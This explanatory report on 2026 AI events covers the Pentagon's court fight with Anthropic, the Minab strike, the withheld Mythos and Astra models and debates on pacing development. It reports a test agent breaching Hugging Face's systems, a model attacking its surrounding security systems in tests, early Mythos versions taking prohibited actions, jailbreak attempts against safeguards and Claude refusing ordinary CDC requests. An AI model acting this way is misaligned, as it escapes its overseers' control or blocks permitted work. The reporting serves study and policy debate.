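Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the court's account, which neither side disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had plenty of other suppliers, and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

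Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

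Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

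Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". That message makes it hard to believe that he regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur. On March 5 the department told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

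| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | March 26: blocked the measures for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
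| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| What came next | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had backed away from its main accusation, that Anthropic had a back door into the software. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the right to free speech. She also found that the department had given the company no proper chance to respond. But she stressed that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

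The appeals court in Washington took a different view, with its majority holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The majority also held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version's behavior through training, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

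The majority has a point about new versions, because a company can train its next model to refuse tasks the last one performed. In May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department tests each version before using it, but tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

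Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading, a defence secretary could probably find a supply chain risk in any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law targeted deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic's petition of October 13 similarly complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

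The case in Washington was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now the label under the 2018 law stands, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors build for those systems. Lin's ruling struck down the much broader ban on doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling.

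### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that the company had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

Under OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may use the system, subject to safety and oversight protocols, for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models, which run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone.

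Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than OpenAI's, but it had no way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted looser terms and kept some technical means of checking compliance. If OpenAI describes the arrangement correctly, the department gave it more continuing influence over a working system than Anthropic ever had. This is odd, because the department had said it feared interference from a supplier. It suggests that the department cared more about the contract terms than about a supplier's access to the system.

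The technical limits may also achieve less than they seem to. Keeping a model off a drone does not prevent a model in a data centre from picking targets for missiles. A filter that screens a request to match phone locations to names may be unable to detect whose phones they are or how the department got the data. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI cannot control how the Pentagon uses its models. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

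Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. In the California case, groups representing government contractors said their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or hearing.

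### Testing the two principles

The department holds that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide which lawful things its armed forces do. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but Amodei is not elected. An army that buys software from ten companies also cannot easily plan around ten sets of private rules. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that commanders face too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. According to Lawfare, the government told the California court that undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians.

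Amodei's example of bought data raises a problem for this principle. An agency could buy the location records of every phone in a city and have a model list everyone who attended a protest, with their employers and friends. If no purchase needs a warrant, the whole project may be legal, largely because making such a list used to take so many analysts that nobody bothered to legislate against it. Most elected representatives have never voted on anything like it, so they can hardly be said to have decided to allow it. The executive also writes some of the rules it promises to follow, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and can rewrite them.

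Anthropic holds that a developer may refuse uses for which its system is unsafe or which the law fails to restrain. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how a model fails, and Amodei told the department in January that his proposals came from that knowledge and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. Suppliers in most industries can also choose what they sell and for what purpose.

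This principle looks worse when someone urgently needs an exception. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say in operations. But if Michael is right, officers with four minutes to stop a wave of missiles might have had to use that time to ask Anthropic for permission. Anthropic could not have stopped them from acting without it, but a defence plan should not depend on breaking a contract.

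Safeguards can also block work that nobody objects to. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. The principle also protects developers with worse judgement or divided loyalties. A supplier with factories in China might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan and call that use unsafe.

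The two sides agreed on more than the insults suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may walk away, and Amodei accepted that the department could replace Anthropic. They disagree about whether a company may sell to the military while keeping conditions stricter than the law.

Anthropic's two reasons deserve different weight. The developer has some of the best evidence on whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, and a government would be reckless to ignore it. Anthropic has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should permit. It can refuse to take part, but a lasting limit has to come from Congress, for example through a rule requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying such data. The department's principle doesn't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for its accounts.

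### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began on February 28. American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the data company Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That day they hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed. There is no serious doubt that the strike killed many children, but how the school became a target is not settled.

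Most of what the public knows about the causes of the strike on an Iranian school comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), they described outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the officials did, since they named AI as only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, the software contributed to the mistake, but the report does not establish whether it misinterpreted accurate information or repeated an error from an old database.

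Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His ignorance is believable, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its model. For the same reason, his assurance describes how the system should work, and he could not check whether it worked that way in Minab. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision.

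### How much time 1,000 decisions leave

If one person approved 1,000 or more targets in a day without a break, they would have at most 86.4 seconds for each on average. That is enough time to read a short summary and look at a picture, but probably not to question either.

No army works like this, however. With 20 teams working in parallel, each target could get about 29 minutes, and with 50 teams it could get 72 minutes. But if a single commander had to approve every strike, that commander would still have 86 seconds for each, however many teams there were. One decision may also cover several targets, such as ten aircraft on the same airfield, which leaves more time for each decision.

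Planning before the war raises the figure even more. If officers had chosen 800 of the targets in the preceding months and found only 200 on the day, twenty teams could have spent 2.4 hours on each new target, and the other 800 might have had days of attention. The school was a fixed site and was hit on the opening day, so planners may well have picked the site in advance. If they did, the 86-second figure has little to do with what went wrong.

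But the information about targets chosen early gets old. The officials' complaint about outdated images fits this explanation better than it fits rushed review, because even an hour spent studying an image taken before a building became a school would not reveal the school.

Checking each target again shortly before launch would address that. If an analyst took 15 minutes to compare each target with a recent image, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, which 21 analysts could cover in a 12-hour shift. The 15 minutes are a guess, and recent images may not exist for every site. Still, the number of strikes alone did not make checking impossible. The reported staff cuts, which according to Erfan had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians, may have mattered more than the speed of the software.

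### Whether anyone had meaningful control

If Bloomberg's account is right, the tracking condition failed in Minab, because neither the software nor the people around it responded to the most important fact about the site, the presence of children. The condition would have been met only if the commanders knew about the school and wanted to hit it anyway, which would be far worse.

Tracing is harder to judge. The person who approved the strike satisfies it only if they understood how Maven arrived at its suggestions and how old its information might be. If they did not, a more senior official might satisfy it, for example one who knew about the old images and the staff cuts and still decided to rely on the system. So the statements by Amodei and Petraeus that a human decides do not show that tracing was satisfied. A human may have approved the school as a target in a few seconds, influenced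 by automation bias after dozens of sound suggestions.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would have made no difference here, because it ruled out only weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, and a person apparently was involved. OpenAI's rule against running models on edge devices would not have applied either, if the analysis took place in a data centre. The contract dispute was about whether to keep a human in the decision, while the reports from Minab raise doubts about what that human knew.

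Most of the missing evidence should be in the department's own records:

- Maven's log for the site, including what it recommended, from which data, and how old the images were. This would show whether the software made the error or inherited it.
- The approval record, with the names of those who signed, what their screens displayed and how long they looked.
- Any warnings about the site, and who received them. Newsweek, citing press reports based on US officials, mentions warnings that people ignored.
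- How often reviewers rejected Maven's suggestions that day, and how many of the targets they accepted turned out to be wrong. A rejection rate near zero would be reassuring only if the suggestions were nearly all correct.
- What the approvers had learned in training about the system's weaknesses, which bears directly on tracing.

The department opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By November 26, almost nine months after the strike, the department had not released them.

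## April to December 2026: capabilities withheld from the public

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer could use a model it already had. In April 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic withheld its newest model from nearly all its customers. OpenAI delayed a model in August for similar reasons. By December both companies were also withholding information about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private.

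| | Mythos (Anthropic) | Astra (OpenAI) | Cryptographic weaknesses (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI could do | Find and exploit unknown software flaws | The same, in many well-protected systems | Find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Who decided to hold it back | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both companies, in consultation with US officials |
| Criteria | Anthropic's own judgement | A written threshold | None published |
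| Who had access meanwhile | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | OpenAI and outside testers | A restricted group |
| Role of governments | US officials advised on access, and later suspended it | OpenAI told the White House and planned tests with agencies | US officials knew early and advised on disclosure |
| What ended the restriction | New safeguards, for the public version | New safeguards, for the public version | Nothing yet, as of early December |

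### How long Anthropic held Mythos back

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and work out how to exploit them, without human help. This ability is useful both for fixing software and for breaking into it. In the model's system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic gave this ability as the main reason for not releasing the model generally.

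Accounts of how long the restriction lasted vary with the start date used. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Dario Amodei dated it from February to June, and puts it at four months. According to Anthropic's documents, staff began using an early version on February 24. The company announced the model and gave it to selected partners on April 7. On June 9 it publicly released Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The public release came 105 days (about three and a half months) after staff began using the early version, and 63 days after the announcement.

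Before first using the model internally, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, a step Anthropic had never taken before. The model passed, but Anthropic later found problems in its safety processes, and early versions of the model occasionally took prohibited actions.

Anthropic's written rules did not require it to hold Mythos back. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as new biological weapons or a model that works against its makers, and Anthropic had judged those risks low. It can make sense to treat a wave of computer break-ins separately from a catastrophe, but doing so left no published rule for when the restriction should start or stop. A company under more pressure from competitors could have released the same model without breaking a similar policy.

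### Choosing the first users

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's announcements describe the kind of organisation it wanted, but not how it chose among those that qualified. Anthropic did not announce until June that it planned a programme to which security organisations could apply.

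The partners used Mythos as a hosted service, so Anthropic kept control of the weights. The terms of use allowed them to do only cybersecurity work with the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

On June 2, after consulting the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which Anthropic acknowledged had been poorly represented in the first group. These organisations therefore started eight weeks after the large technology companies.

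### What the partners found and fixed

By May 22, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

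Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Here the numbers shrink quickly between finding a flaw and fixing it:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
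| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked because some maintainers had asked for them that way. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 reported flaws. Most were still within the 90 days that the software industry normally allows for a fix, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that were released without an announcement. But it also admitted that the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

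Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Together with the 455 it had reported without seeing a fix, the company knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws that were probably still open. That list would be extremely valuable to an attacker. It also suggests that Anthropic's money was in the wrong place, since it offered 25 times as much for using the model as it donated to open-source security. (Some of the credits did pay for fixes, because partners also used Mythos to write them.)

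Organisations that could change their own code did much better at fixing flaws. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Not all of those flaws were serious, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that progress depends heavily on having staff to install the fixes.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until users have installed the fix, but an independent auditor could still check the totals. Schneier is partly right about the other models, since Anthropic itself wrote that many public models could find large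 numbers of flaws. But Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, which is hard to explain if it had no advantage. That advantage may have been greater in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

### What ended the restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 once it thought its own safeguards were good enough, without waiting for maintainers to fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, or attempts at distillation, and pass them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a way round all the safeguards at once and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

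The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but not the hacking ability that had worried Anthropic. Only the partners still had access to that, now through Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

Three days later, US government export controls led Anthropic to switch both versions off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the launch partners, who had got Fable to identify some software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

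On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 access for "certain trusted partners", according to the department's letter, reported by Fortune (2026). These were all American organisations. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners, including those abroad. The order was meant to keep a dangerous tool from attackers, but for two weeks or more it also denied the tool to the defenders Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a wide release.

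One rival had come close before June 9. In April, AISI had found a similar jump in GPT-5.5's hacking ability. Open-weight models took longer. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. By October, four months later, Anthropic was saying that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, Constantin reports. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in November.

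The restriction also cost Anthropic something. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI had a written rule for this situation. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

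On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The word "voluntarily" implies that OpenAI could have said nothing.

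OpenAI had already paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks because of the attack on Hugging Face in July, and had held back its largest planned run for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra had not taken part in the attack. But OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported, and its monitoring had not covered every test in which models used tools. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a considerable burden for a company short of time and chips.

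On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The model came out in early September, so press accounts that place the delay in that month are referring to when it ended. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much later Astra came out than it otherwise would have, because the company had not announced a release date.

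OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for releasing Astra. In a set of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

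OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with difficult tasks that a model could avoid by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with the failure it knew about, but weaker evidence about failures it has not seen yet.

The delay gave outside defenders much less than Project Glasswing had. OpenAI did not publish how many flaws those defenders found or fixed in those weeks. It said only that Astra had found two unknown flaws during one test and that the company was reporting them. OpenAI spent most of the delay on its own safeguards. After the release, a small group of testers, whom OpenAI did not name in its announcement, got the advanced hacking functions first. Other defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak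 Blue.

No published test showed an open-weight model matching Astra before its release. Still, the companies did not expect the advantage to last. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

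### The cryptographic weaknesses

In July, Anthropic had published new attacks on cryptography that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing them did little harm, and it let other cryptographers check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at this at close to the best possible time. Organisations are replacing older methods with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI can test the replacements before everyone depends on them.

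The later findings do concern cryptography in use. On December 2, three US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of it, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, one of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if an attack is still difficult but would do great damage once somebody managed it.

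Three days later the two companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

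A maintainer can often fix a software flaw in two weeks, but a mathematical weakness can't be fixed that way, so every organisation that relies on the affected method has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing it several years from now and have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Most other organisations will probably take longer because they have fewer engineers and know less about the danger.

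Naming the algorithm would help organisations decide which systems to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look. For now the companies and the NSA are asking everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, which protects organisations without telling them exactly what was wrong. That seems a reasonable compromise for a few months, but it becomes harder to defend if organisations delay the move because they cannot tell how urgent it is.

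Nobody has published a measure of how far the switch has progressed since the warning. There is no public evidence that a rival has found the same weaknesses, but two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could. Outsiders also cannot work out how long officials knew before they warned the public, because the dates are missing.

The joint statement defended this kind of research, although pausing it would leave fewer findings to protect and fewer people who could leak one. The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Fortune that week, Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

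Goldwasser's argument is persuasive as long as other laboratories are close behind. A pause by two American companies would not stop a foreign one, and defenders would lose their early warning. But the argument does not show that the companies alone should decide what to do with the results. Her two recommendations can also conflict, since more research produces more secrets to keep.

### Who was protected first

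In all three cases, private companies had a large say in who was protected first. The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. That knowledge is also worth money. The joint statement did not reveal whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin, so anyone who knew could have traded on the answer. Bitcoin's price moved by about 3% after the statement appeared.

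Project Glasswing raises the same concern in a milder form. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Claude through their cloud services, were among the first users. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so its competitors had reason to wonder why it was chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and needed to convince investors as well as governments. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". A restriction can be both necessary and good publicity, but a company that benefits from it should not be the only judge of whether it is needed.

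Defenders of the restrictions reply that immediate release would have been worse. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos to attack nearly all the world's software. Willison (2026), an independent developer, also endorsed the restrictions in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Repair times support their argument, since maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos had found. If everyone had got the model on the same day, attackers could have used many flaws for at least that long, and for longer wherever users were slow to install the fix.

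Starting with companies whose software is widely used also made sense. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits. This works less well for a hospital whose old equipment no longer gets fixes, or for a water company that runs software written specially for it. They needed help with their own systems, and the first organisations from those industries got it in June.

The companies can also answer that they informed the US government. Anthropic consulted US officials about expanding access to Mythos, OpenAI told the White House about Astra, and both reported the cryptographic weaknesses. This gave officials a chance to object, but informing a government is not the same as asking its permission. The companies also dealt mostly with one government, although the software and cryptography are used worldwide.

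A neutral board like the one researchers proposed in 2021 could choose early users by published criteria and let organisations appeal. It would have to work quickly, because Anthropic held Mythos back for only a little over three months. Moving the choice from the company to the state does not by itself make it neutral. When the Commerce Department began approving users in June, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before partners abroad that ran the same vulnerable software.

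## July to December 2026: AI leaders on slowing development

A developer that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it to build the next one. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue about whether that work should slow down. Most of them spoke of "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and each generation speeds up the next.

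### The events of the summer

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had reached Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that in the same month, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on pacing AI development. Some signatories had presumably worked with unreleased models, and many probably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so the letter was harder to dismiss than a petition from outsiders. But because people chose whether to sign, the letter does not show what most employees think. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic also influenced the debate.

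By then the companies themselves were publishing similar warnings. On June 4 Anthropic released *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Internal results led Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to expect self-improvement within a few years, according to *An alien mind*, a commentary on his views.

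AI already does some of the work of building AI. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes three stages. At first, humans design the experiments and write the code with AI's help. Later, AI does most of the work while humans supervise. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with nobody involved. Parekh thinks the industry is in the middle stage.

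There is also a safety argument for letting AI do this research. Fortune noted in September that some people hope it will find better ways to align AI. Many safety researchers doubt that alignment would improve as quickly as everything else.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with equally misaligned goals could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

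That forecast assumes that agents become more capable while their alignment stays about as bad. OpenAI's later testing gives some reason to hope that alignment will improve, since its next model, Astra, never attacked the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the incident. But Amodei pointed out that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, so a fix at OpenAI alone would not solve the problem.

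Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them to prepare for dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models go wrong, so they could now use the extra time. He thought that even one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

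His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

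Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Testers who get only a finished model can learn what it does but not whether the company has used it for research, which an evaluator with access to internal systems might discover.

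The remaining steps depend on other people. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to delay new models could look like a violation. Governments would have to permit such an agreement or impose the limits themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Parekh reports that xAI founder Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to very little until someone specifies by how much.

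Anthropic followed up on its promise in October by agreeing to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This independent finding supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

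### The five principles of November 30

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published eleven weeks after the first essay, turned the plan into an outline for a law. Amodei still opposed a full stop. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because of its benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

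The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would rest on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined process.
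- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily would become compulsory for all frontier companies.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reach certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use without matching gains in safety and security.

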